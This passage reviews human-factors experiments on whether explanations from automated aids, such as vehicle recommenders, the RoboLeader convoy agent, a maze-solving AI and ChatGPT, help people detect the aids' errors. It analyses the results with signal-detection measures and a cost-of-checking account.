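In this task, accepting a wrong recommendation was as bad as rejecting a right one, since either mistake sent the worse vehicle. The odds that a recommendation was right were 3 to 1, so the best threshold for agreeing (c) was about −0.61 with less detail and −0.51 with more. Participants' thresholds were −0.25 and −0.39. They were too reluctant to agree in both cases, but extra detail brought them closer to the best threshold.

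The reply is correct for this experiment, but only because accepting a flawed plan and rejecting a sound one counted as equally bad. If accepting a flawed plan were three times as bad, the best c would be zero, and the extra detail would have moved people further from it. Losing a vehicle is probably more than three times as bad as sending a slower one, so the same display could make decisions worse in the field.

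### Telling people how confident the aid is

About half of the participants also saw how confident the Recommender was in each recommendation. The researchers told them that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, which matched how often the Recommender was right. In principle, the confidence levels should have drawn attention to the recommendations that most needed checking, and the bar graphs should have helped people check them.

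Overall, the Recommender's statements of confidence made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they didn't make the extra detail more useful. But participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted fewer right recommendations when it was only somewhat confident. Response bias (c) was −0.23 for "somewhat confident" and −0.53 for "highly confident", while sensitivity (d') didn't differ significantly.

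This was sensible, since a recommendation that is right 90% of the time deserves more trust than one that is right 60% of the time. By the formula above, the best value of c was about −0.22 for the less confident recommendations and −1.22 for the more confident ones, so people were almost exactly right about the former and still too sceptical of the latter. Even so, they caught fewer of the errors that came with high confidence, which may be the ones that matter most in practice. Each participant saw only five such errors per block of 100 missions, so the 64% estimate is less certain than the other rates.

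This result is less favourable to statements of confidence than the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, in which accurate statements improved people's judgment. The results may differ because participants in the vehicle task could already judge the recommendations fairly well without such statements, while readers of the language model's answers had little other information to judge them by.

### Do other experiments find the same pattern?

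*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of vehicle task but also varied the aid's reliability. People accepted 94% of right recommendations with a high level of detail and 88% with a medium level. The level of detail again had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe two other experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which sensitivity improved mainly because people accepted more right recommendations. They also cite Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), whose participants rejected fewer wrong recommendations and had lower sensitivity when they saw more detail.

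Asking people to be careful doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received messages telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. More detail improved accuracy, but the messages neither improved accuracy nor increased the benefit of the detail.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let participants decide when to see the extra information. Participants asked for it on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would be riskier. Being able to choose didn't make them more accurate. In these two studies, giving everyone more detail made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled all their studies to date that used the vehicle task, they found that more detail improved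 accuracy overall, reduced workload and raised trust. The benefit is therefore probably real, but small enough that a single study can miss it.

This evidence on vehicles comes mainly from students and other novices. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found better performance with more transparency. However, those experts often supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation after another. Their better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean that they caught more of the system's mistakes.

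### An aid for avoiding collisions at sea

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, obtained weaker results with a different task. Their participants steered a ship on a collision course with another. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right, and the participant then chose which way to turn. Participants had learned a navigation rule that normally favours turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

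In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade took the rule into account, along with safety and efficiency. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% in an earlier study by Wickens and colleagues (2020), which used a version of Caskade that didn't take the rule into account. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the increase to recommendations to turn left, against the rule. People presumably found these easier to accept once they knew that Caskade made them despite taking the rule into account.

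More compliance was useful because Caskade was right on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was necessary. When its advice was right, people who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels on the screen, compared with 32 for people who didn't. But participants followed 68% of its wrong recommendations and 72% of its right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. These rates give a d' of only about 0.1, which means participants could barely tell right advice from wrong.

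People had followed wrong recommendations even more often in the earlier study, 85% of the time, so the new instructions might have improved people's judgment. This is doubtful, because each person saw only four wrong recommendations and the experiment had no control group of its own. Caskade's calculations had also changed, so the studies differed in the aid itself as well as in the explanations. Pharmer and colleagues give two figures for how often people in the earlier study followed advice to turn left, 48% and 63%, so the new figure of 61% is either a large rise or no rise. They report in the results that steering became safer than in the earlier study, but deny it in the general discussion.

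The second experiment did have a control group. Half of its 56 participants saw a percentage showing Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, and half saw the recommendation alone. Caskade was now wrong on eight of the 32 turns. The d' and c values in this table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Participants saw | Accepted when Caskade was right | Accepted when Caskade was wrong | d' | c |
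|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 74.5% | 51.3% | 0.63 | −0.35 |
| The recommendation and its confidence | 76.2% | 60.6% | 0.44 | −0.49 |

If anything, people were worse at judging the advice when they saw the confidence ratings, but neither difference in acceptance was statistically significant. For wrong recommendations, the data are about twice as likely if the ratings have no effect as if they have one, which is weak evidence of no effect. Average trust also did not differ significantly, at 7.2 out of 10 with the ratings and 8.1 without them.

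Caskade's confidence ratings varied much less than its accuracy, so they gave participants little help in judging which recommendations to follow. On the hardest problems, Caskade was right 59% of the time but displayed a confidence of 65% to 69%. On the easiest, it was always right but displayed only 75% to 80%. Participants as a whole followed 81% of recommendations on easy problems and 64% on hard ones, so many had probably learned from the feedback which problems Caskade was more likely to get wrong. The experiment is good evidence against this display but much weaker evidence against accurate statements of uncertainty.

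An experiment on a different kind of judgment found more trust without better error detection. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants worked with an aid that was right 87% of the time. Those who received an explanation rated their trust in the aid at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't. The two groups agreed with the aid about equally often overall (88% and 86%). Participants followed wrong advice 71% of the time on average, and the explanation had no effect on that rate.

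### What the pooled studies measure

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined the results of many transparency experiments in a meta-analysis. Pharmer and colleagues report that it found transparency made people working with automation faster, more accurate and more dependent on the automation. They call the effect on accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. By the usual convention, a large effect is 0.8 of a standard deviation, a medium one 0.5 and a small one 0.2.

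Rajabiyazdi reports a less favourable result in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an earlier review of five experiments, in which people seemed to use automation more accurately when it was transparent, but adding more transparency did not consistently improve their performance. In the convoy experiments, for example, a simple reason helped, but an additional detail undid the benefit.

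Even a large average effect on accuracy wouldn't show that people catch more errors, because agreeing more often with a mostly reliable aid also raises accuracy. Sargent and colleagues found that dependence increased, which makes this a serious possibility. To settle the question, a meta-analysis would have to combine the rates for right and wrong recommendations separately, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft reported them.

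### Did people check the reasoning or use the answer?

The gains in d' are also hard to credit to explanations, because the fuller displays may have helped people choose the better plan directly, without helping them examine the planner's reasoning. In the experiments by Mercado and Stowers, for instance, the fullest displays could show that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed was uncertain. An operator who knows this fact about the mission can compare the two plans herself, and might do just as well without an explanation.

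The 2024 experiment is different because both conditions showed the weights, the vehicles' figures and the weather. The extra detail was the Recommender's own arithmetic. This let people compare two bars and skip the sums when the Recommender was right, but when it was wrong, the bars were wrong too. In the example with the rain, the graph would show a travel time of 20 minutes for the ground vehicle, with no rain symbol above it. To catch the mistake, the participant had to notice that the symbol was missing, which meant going back to the map.

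In a tenth of the cases where the Recommender chose the right vehicle, its calculation contained an error that was too small to change the result or in a direction that didn't affect it. The researchers included these cases so that participants couldn't reject every plan with a visible error. A careful participant therefore had 25 seconds to find the error and work out whether it changed the recommendation.

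This would explain why people accepted more correct recommendations but didn't reject more wrong ones. The decision times also fit this explanation. People reached correct decisions a second faster with more on the screen, whereas checking the graphs against the map would probably have slowed them down. The researchers suggest that people don't always process such information thoroughly enough to verify the advice.

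*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested the effects of additional information and recommendations separately. Participants chose between vehicles with no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each did so both with and without a recommendation. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate. Additional information made decisions faster and raised trust, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. If the information helped mainly by letting people work out the better plan themselves, it should also have improved accuracy without a recommendation.

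Recommendations also made people worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. The researchers infer that people examined the information more closely when they had to decide for themselves. Yet with a recommendation, the same people chose the better vehicle more often and more quickly. Hiding the recommendation to make operators more alert to false information would therefore risk slower and less accurate decisions on most missions.

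## The view that a moderate amount of detail works best

A designer could keep the recommendation and limit the detail that comes with it. On this view, a short reason gives the operator something to check, which a recommendation alone does not, and avoids listing so many considerations that the operator may miss the one that matters.

On this view, d' should first rise with detail and then fall. The first reason usually helps the operator most, because it states the fact the plan depends on. Each further item adds less information, but she still has to read it and work out how it fits with the rest. Eventually, another item takes more attention than it is worth.

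The main evidence comes from two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, which Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. They expected that showing people some of the agent's reasoning would help, but that showing more would overload them. They compared this to the inverted U that psychologists often observe with stress, where performance improves as stress increases up to a point and then declines.

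### Guiding a convoy with RoboLeader

In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 each supervised a convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic. The participant then accepted the detour or kept to the original route.

Each participant completed three half-hour missions. RoboLeader suggested six detours per mission, four right and two wrong, for a total of 12 right and 6 wrong. Messages from a commander confirmed some hazards and reported that others had cleared. If the hazard had cleared, the original route was safe and the participant should have rejected the detour. Participants had all the information they needed, but had to pick it out of a stream of messages, some meant for other units. They also watched the vehicles'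 cameras for threats and answered questions about their surroundings.

Three groups of 20 people saw different versions of RoboLeader's suggestions:

- **Recommendation only.** RoboLeader recommended changing the route and gave no reason.
- **Reason.** RoboLeader also named the hazard, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED". (An IED is an improvised explosive device.)
- **Reason and age.** RoboLeader added how many hours ago it had received the report of the hazard, as in "TOR: 1", where TOR stands for "time of report".

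The values of d' and c in this table are calculated from each group's average numbers of mistakes.

| | Recommendation only | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| d' | 1.37 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.79 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
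| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |

Naming the hazard reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%. They also rejected slightly more right suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. People therefore detected errors better, which mostly did not happen in the experiments on choosing between two vehicles. This is probably because the reason told people what to look for. For example, someone who reads "Potential IED" can check whether the commander has reported that the bomb is gone.

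Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. People shown both the reason and the age accepted 44% of wrong suggestions, significantly more than people shown the reason alone. Eight people in the experiment accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those people had seen only recommendations. Of the 17 people who accepted none, 15 had seen reasons, with or without the age.

### Worse judgment or a lower threshold?

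Seeing the age of the report clearly made people readier to accept suggestions, since their threshold for accepting (c) fell from −0.23 to −0.69. It is less clear how much worse they became at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The table shows their sensitivity (d') falling from 2.21 to 1.68, but Wright and colleagues give different figures for rejected right suggestions when they compare their two experiments. With those figures, d' falls only from about 2.3 to 2.1, and nearly all of the harm comes from the lower threshold. Some loss of sensitivity is still likely, because the overall scores of the group that saw the ages fit the table's figures better.

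Overall scores also changed less than the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. Out of 18 decisions, people averaged 14.1 correct with the recommendation only, 15.7 with a reason and 14.7 with a reason and its age. The rise narrowly missed statistical significance, and the fall was not close to significant. A conference paper on the same task, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), reports simply that performance decreased when RoboLeader's reasoning became more transparent. The evidence for an inverted U is strong for accepting wrong suggestions but weak for overall accuracy.

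Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency. That may be too harsh, because they had told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Accepting a wrong suggestion therefore meant an unnecessary detour, while rejecting a right one could send the convoy towards a bomb. The experimenters scored the two mistakes equally, but a sensible participant might have considered the second one worse.

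The best threshold depends strongly on how bad each kind of mistake is. The odds that a suggestion was right were 2 to 1. If accepting a wrong suggestion is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best c for people who saw a reason is about −0.31, close to their actual −0.23, and the other two groups were too ready to accept. But if rejecting a right suggestion is three times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the best values for the three groups are about −1.31, −0.81 and −1.07, and all three were too sceptical. People who saw a reason had a higher d', which is an advantage in either case.

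### People trusted the best version least

Stated trust was lower in the groups that caught more errors. People who saw a reason caught the most errors and reported the least trust. Trust was significantly higher among those who also saw the reason's age, but not significantly higher among those who saw only the recommendation.

Participants also found RoboLeader hardest to use when it gave a reason without the age. That version worked best, but a designer who relied on users' ratings would have rejected it. Participants rated its usability at 40.8 on a scale from 8 to 56, compared with 46.8 for the version that gave only the recommendation and 45.8 for the one that gave both the reason and the age.

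Wright and colleagues suggest that people who saw a reason were more critical of RoboLeader, so they trusted it less and caught more of its mistakes. This seems plausible, but people answered the questionnaire only after all three missions, so the experiment can't show whether lower trust led them to check more or whether finding mistakes lowered their trust.

### Not looking, or looking and getting lost

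The people who saw only recommendations and the people who saw ages as well as reasons both accepted many wrong suggestions, but the causes may differ. One person may accept a suggestion without looking at the evidence against it, while another may look at all the evidence and fail to put it together. A reminder to check might help the first person, but the second is already checking and probably needs a simpler display.

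Eye movements can help to distinguish complacency from overload. An area-of-interest analysis divides the screen into regions, such as the map and the message windows, and records where people look. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) combined this analysis with people's decisions in the convoy task. The researchers concluded that people who saw only recommendations were probably complacent. People who saw the most reasoning were more likely "overwhelmed by the amount and/or type of information" and had difficulty using it to decide.

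This evidence is useful because the number of mistakes alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. But eye movements show where people look but not what they understand, so someone who stares at the time of a report may be struggling to interpret it, or may have decided that a recent report is good enough.

Decision times are even harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues expected complacent people to decide quickly. But the people who saw a reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions and accepted them fastest, in 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds for the other two groups. That average is uncertain because only 11 people in the group accepted any wrong suggestions, but it gives little support to the idea that quick decisions are a sign of complacency.

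The workload ratings don't suggest that people who saw ages felt overwhelmed. They rated time pressure at 46 out of 100 and frustration at 34, while people who saw a reason alone rated them at 62 and 49. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another paper on the task, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), reports that the ambiguous information increased effort. But in the laboratory's full report, average effort was almost the same for people who saw ages (72) as for those who saw a reason alone (71), and highest for those who saw only the recommendation (76).

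People who saw the ages also scored higher than people who saw only a reason on questions about the people and vehicles they had passed. The full report suggests that those who saw the ages may have neglected the route decisions to watch their surroundings. If so, their problem was partly attention, and "overwhelmed" describes it poorly. People may also feel relaxed because they have stopped trying to make sense of a confusing message, so low ratings of time pressure don't rule out overload.

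### When people could see hazards on both routes

In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards on the current route but none on the detour. Wright and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 new participants, whose map showed hazards on both routes.

RoboLeader's reasons also changed to list every hazard on the map and how heavily each one counted in its recommendation. A typical message listed a potential IED (high), a potential sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The fullest version also gave the age of each report. People who saw only recommendations received the same kind of message as before.

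| | Recommendation only | Reasons | Reasons and ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| d' | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| c | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Decision time (seconds) | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

Reasons now made almost no difference. None of the differences in mistakes, trust or overall workload was statistically significant. Showing the ages may still have done some harm, since people who saw them accepted the most wrong suggestions. But only four people in the whole experiment accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, so a few individuals strongly affect these averages.

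The experiments don't establish that people who know more about their situation can do without the planner's reasons. The clearest test of the fuller map's effect compares the people in each experiment who saw only recommendations, because RoboLeader gave neither group a reason. With the fuller map, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions (1.00 instead of 3.25) but also rejected far more right ones (3.75 instead of 0.85). They were about as good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d' was 1.46 instead of 1.37) but more reluctant to accept suggestions (c rose by about one standard deviation).

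So the fuller map mainly made people more reluctant to accept detours. Wright and colleagues similarly suggest that hazards on the alternative route gave people more reasons to reject it. They warn that the low number of wrong acceptances in the second experiment means little by itself.

This also limits what the second experiment can show about reasons. People who saw only recommendations accepted one wrong suggestion on average, so adding reasons could not have reduced that number by much. But they also rejected almost a third of the right suggestions. Reasons could have helped with that but didn't, so the low number of wrong suggestions accepted explains only part of the result.

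### How far the two experiments can be compared

Wright and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other. They recruited both samples from the same university's participant pool, so large differences between the people are unlikely. But in the second experiment the map showed more, RoboLeader's reasons were longer, and the detour could have visible dangers of its own. If reasons helped less in that experiment, any of these changes could be responsible.

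The researchers compared the experiments separately at each level of reasoning. That doesn't directly test whether reasons helped more in one experiment than in the other, but the published averages and standard errors allow a rough calculation:

- **Adding a reason** reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by 2.1 in the first experiment and 0.1 in the second. The gap between these effects is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.
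- **Adding the age** increased the number by 1.5 in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. This gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the harm could have been equally large in both.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that reasons reduced wrong acceptances more in the first setting than in the second, but they don't establish why. They give little evidence that a fuller map protects people from the harm of the extra item. According to the technical report's summary, more information about the surroundings may reduce some of the negative effects of transparency, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

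Each experiment also had 20 people per group, which gave it a good chance of detecting medium to large effects but not smaller ones. The finding that reasons had "little effect" in the second experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### Did the age do harm by its amount or by its ambiguity?

The view that moderate detail works best predicts that people would have done worse with almost any further item, because they already had nearly as much detail as they could use. But the item that Wright and colleagues added was also hard to interpret. They told participants what the time meant but not how to use it in their decisions.

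Suppose RoboLeader recommends a detour because someone reported a potential IED six hours ago. The report may be out of date, which is a reason to reject the detour, but a bomb can stay by a road for much longer than six hours, so the detour may still be needed. The participant needs to know whether the commander's latest message is newer than the report, and can't tell that from the report's age alone.

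The amount of detail is unlikely to explain the result of the first experiment, because the extra item was only a few characters long. The researchers expected it to make a negligible difference to reading time. The simulation also paused from when participants acknowledged a suggestion until they decided, so they had time to read a slightly longer message.

The second experiment also counts against the idea that the amount of detail determines whether an explanation does harm. Its message with three hazards and their weights was longer than the harmful message in the first experiment, which gave one hazard and its age. Yet people who read the longer message accepted slightly fewer wrong suggestions than people who read no reasons. The two messages can't be compared directly, because the fuller map in the second experiment made everybody more cautious. But within that experiment, adding several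 hazards and their weights did no visible harm, while adding ages may have.

Some evidence supports the other side. In the second experiment, people spotted about 40 threats on the cameras when they saw ages, compared with 48 when they saw reasons alone, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Interpreting three ages may have taken attention from the cameras. People with a smaller working memory, who could hold less information in mind at once, also accepted more wrong suggestions. However, if overload from RoboLeader's messages were the cause, working memory should have mattered more as the messages became longer. The researchers found no significant sign of this in how many wrong suggestions people rejected.

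*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) is an earlier example of what overload can look like in route planning. Participants guided a team of soldiers through a city, choosing between route segments that used up different amounts of the team's energy. The simplest display showed only a map with the segments coloured by difficulty. A fuller one added the exact demands in a text box and a bar graph, and the fullest also included predictions.

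People decided fastest with the simplest display. With the fullest display, they no longer agreed on which source of information was best, and many preferred one that was unsuitable for the mission. When the team also had a robot with its own battery and fuel, people who failed the mission took longer than those who succeeded, but only with the fullest display. This is consistent with some people searching through the extra information without finding what they needed. But participants chose routes themselves, so the study did not directly test whether they would catch a planner's mistakes.

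The amount of detail and its ambiguity may also interact. The same study cites Westerbeek and Maes (2013), who found that people using cluttered maps of New York City more often missed essential information and relied on less important details. A long message is harmless if the reader knows which part matters, but even a short one can mislead her by drawing her attention to something she can't interpret.

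A third possibility is that showing a report's age made RoboLeader's suggestions more convincing. A time makes a report look more precise, and a report from an hour ago sounds fresh. People who saw the ages trusted RoboLeader more and accepted more of its suggestions, as predicted by the view that detail wins acceptance. If they took the age as evidence that a suggestion was sound, they should have accepted more wrong suggestions when the report was recent than when it was old. The report's age should have mattered less if seeing it merely confused them.

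An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the length and clarity of the extra item independently. One group could see "TOR: 6", a second could see a message that the report is older than the commander's latest update, and a third could see an equally long message that adds no information. A fourth could see "TOR: 6" after training in how to use it. If the amount of detail is the problem, the clear message should do as much harm as the empty one. If ambiguity is the problem, the clear message and the training should both help people reject more wrong suggestions.

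Without such a test, the advice to give a moderate amount of detail is hard to apply. Wright and colleagues compared three levels in each experiment, so any result where the middle level does best will look like an inverted U, whether the cause is the amount of information or one badly chosen item. Designers also can't tell in advance what counts as moderate, because the "moderate" message in the second experiment contained more information than the "excessive" one in the first.

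## The view that ease of checking matters more than detail

The amount of detail in an explanation may matter less than how cheaply it lets people find out whether a plan is sound.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea further. It argues that someone who receives a suggestion from an AI can accept it unchecked, do the work herself, or use the explanation to check it. She weighs the effort of each option against what she might gain, usually without noticing. On this account, overreliance is partly a choice, and people will accept fewer suggestions unchecked if checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

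On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they did not make the AI's answers easier to check. In one experiment, people answered reading comprehension questions, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal with the help of the AI's estimates for each ingredient, which were just as hard to judge as the total.

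### When is a plan worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their account in words. As an inequality, it says that a person checks a plan when:

P(plan is flawed) × P(check finds the flaw) × loss from a flawed plan > cost of checking

The left side is the expected gain from checking. If the check is equally thorough with and without the explanation, the explanation changes her decision only when:

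cost of checking with the explanation < expected gain < cost of checking unaided

An explanation doesn't change whether a user checks a plan if the expected gain from checking already justified the effort without it, or still doesn't justify the effort with it. In the first case she would have checked anyway, and in the second she accepts the plan unchecked, however good the explanation is.

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, a flawed plan wastes an hour, and a careful check always finds the flaw. The expected gain from checking a plan is then six minutes. The eleven-action plan for the robot with the balls takes perhaps two minutes to check by hand, so the operator checks it even without an explanation. An explanation that cuts this to one minute saves her time but doesn't prevent any more errors.

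Suppose a user thinks a plan is worth checking only if it takes less than six minutes. A plan with 300 actions might take 50 minutes to check by hand, so she wouldn't check it. A long written justification that reduces this to 40 minutes wouldn't change her decision, but a map that lets her check the whole plan in four minutes would.

Her decision depends just as much on how much time a flawed plan wastes and how often plans are flawed. If a flawed plan wastes ten hours, the expected gain from checking rises to an hour, and she checks the long plan even without help. If the planner improves until only one plan in a hundred is flawed, the expected gain falls to 36 seconds, and she stops checking even the short plan. So as a planner improves, checks have to become quicker for people to keep doing them.

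### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this view in five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, any path it gave went through a wall.

The researchers varied three things:

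- **Difficulty of the task.** The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard).
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the path drawn on the maze, or the same path in words ("left, left, up, right").
- **Payment.** In one experiment, each correct answer earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents.

The table shows how much each change reduced the odds that people accepted a wrong suggestion. The researchers' estimates appear to be in log-odds, which the table converts to ordinary odds. A sixfold reduction in the odds, for example, would lower an acceptance rate from 50% to about 14%.

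| Comparison | People | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion fell by a factor of | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path or no path, easy mazes | 170 | 1.2 | 0.2 to 9 |
| Drawn path or no path, medium mazes | 170 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8 |
| Drawn path or no path, hard mazes | 170 | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Drawn or written path, medium mazes | 170 | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Drawn or written path, hard mazes | 170 | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
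| 50-cent or one-cent bonus, hard mazes | 114 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4 |

The comparison of drawn and written paths is the best evidence for this view. Both groups received the same moves, and so the same amount of detail, but those shown the drawn path could see at a glance where it hit a wall. In an exploratory analysis, people who read the written path accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no path. This is also mild evidence against the view that detail makes people more likely to accept suggestions, although a list of turns is not very persuasive writing.

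In the hard mazes, the drawn path also raised overall accuracy. People were probably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because most suggestions were right and people who had only become more suspicious would have become less accurate.

The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. The intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap a great deal. Every pilot participant had solved the easy mazes alone, which left few wrong acceptances for an explanation to prevent.

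A small follow-up tried to make errors impossible to miss. For 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. For another 16, the path stopped at the wall, which was not clearly better than drawing the whole path. The blue-path result shows that overreliance can disappear, at least in a small group. But a planner that could mark its own illegal moves would not normally propose them, so a real version would need a second program to check the planner.

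The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations by asking 76 participants to choose between full payment without an explanation and a smaller payment with one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one. This fits the view that ease of checking matters more than detail, though 19 credits were worth only about two cents.

The researchers had first tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped early because the effects did not look large, and concluded that even their "hard" passages were easy to skim. They may be right, but their supporting evidence comes from a task they chose after another had failed to show the effect.

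### How closely do mazes resemble plans?

A path through a maze is a plan in the strict sense. The entrance is the initial state, the exit is the goal, and each move has the precondition that no wall is in the way. Someone who traces the path with a finger does the same check as someone who works through the robot's eleven actions.

Still, participants who got no explanation saw only the name of an exit, whereas an operator who approves plans can normally see the plan. Comparing drawn with written paths is therefore more relevant to operators than comparing a drawn path with no path.

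The mazes also contained only one kind of planner error, an illegal move, and every wall was visible on an accurate map. A delivery robot's map might leave out a locked door, so that a route through the door looks legal. Drawing the route in red would help people check it against the map quickly, but they still wouldn't find the error. The experiments give good reason to expect that clear displays help people find illegal steps, but little reason to think they help people notice that a plan is inefficient or relies on false information.

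### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld draw an analogy to NP-complete problems in computer science, which can take exponentially long to solve but whose proposed solutions are quick to check. An explanation like the drawn path leaves the slow search to the machine, so the person only has to do the quick check. An explanation of how the machine reached its answer, such as a list of the factors it weighed most heavily, usually doesn't make the answer quick to check.

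Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The match is perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were public. Without an independent measure of how hard an answer is to verify, the claim can become circular, since any explanation that helps will look verifiable afterwards.

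Fok and Weld point out limits to this argument. A legal path proves that a maze has a solution, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none, and a single path doesn't show that no shorter one exists. They conjecture that if people were asked which of three exits is nearest, drawing the shortest path to each would help them, but drawing only one would not. Nobody had tested this, and a reader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest to its exit.

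Planners face the same difficulty when a plan must be optimal as well as valid. The list of eleven actions proves that the robot's plan works but not that it is the shortest. An argument about the minimum number of actions is more useful for checking that. Each of the four balls needs one pickup and one drop, for a total of eight actions, and a robot with two arms needs two loaded trips and one trip back, which adds three. No plan can therefore have fewer than eleven actions, and a reader can confirm this in seconds. Few real planning problems have such a short proof, but the example shows that the kind of detail that makes checking easiest can differ from one kind of error to another.

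Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, relying on the AI is sensible even in the rare cases when it is wrong. The same conclusion follows from the inequality, because the expected gain from checking is close to zero.

### Explanations that are quick to read

An explanation can save a lot of time without making anything easier to verify. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed this with the now outdated GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Some read ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation, while others read ten Wikipedia passages without a verdict.

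The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 74% and 73%, compared with 59% for people who had no help. But people took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. A designer who looked only at these averages would choose the explanation.

The averages don't show a large difference on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. On those claims, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more care. People given both the passages and the explanation took the longest and were no more accurate than people given only the passages.

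Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This raised accuracy to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had originally got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. If agreement with ChatGPT's original verdict counts as acceptance, d' was about 0.75 with either display, while c rose from −0.76 to −0.23. The second argument therefore made people less willing to accept ChatGPT's verdict but no better at telling when it was wrong.

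The result is a problem for any version of the view that equates ease of checking with speed. People who were given explanations decided quickly because they had stopped looking for evidence. The effort needed to find out whether the answer is right should matter instead, and the explanations did little to reduce it.

### Finding the wrong step in a model's reasoning

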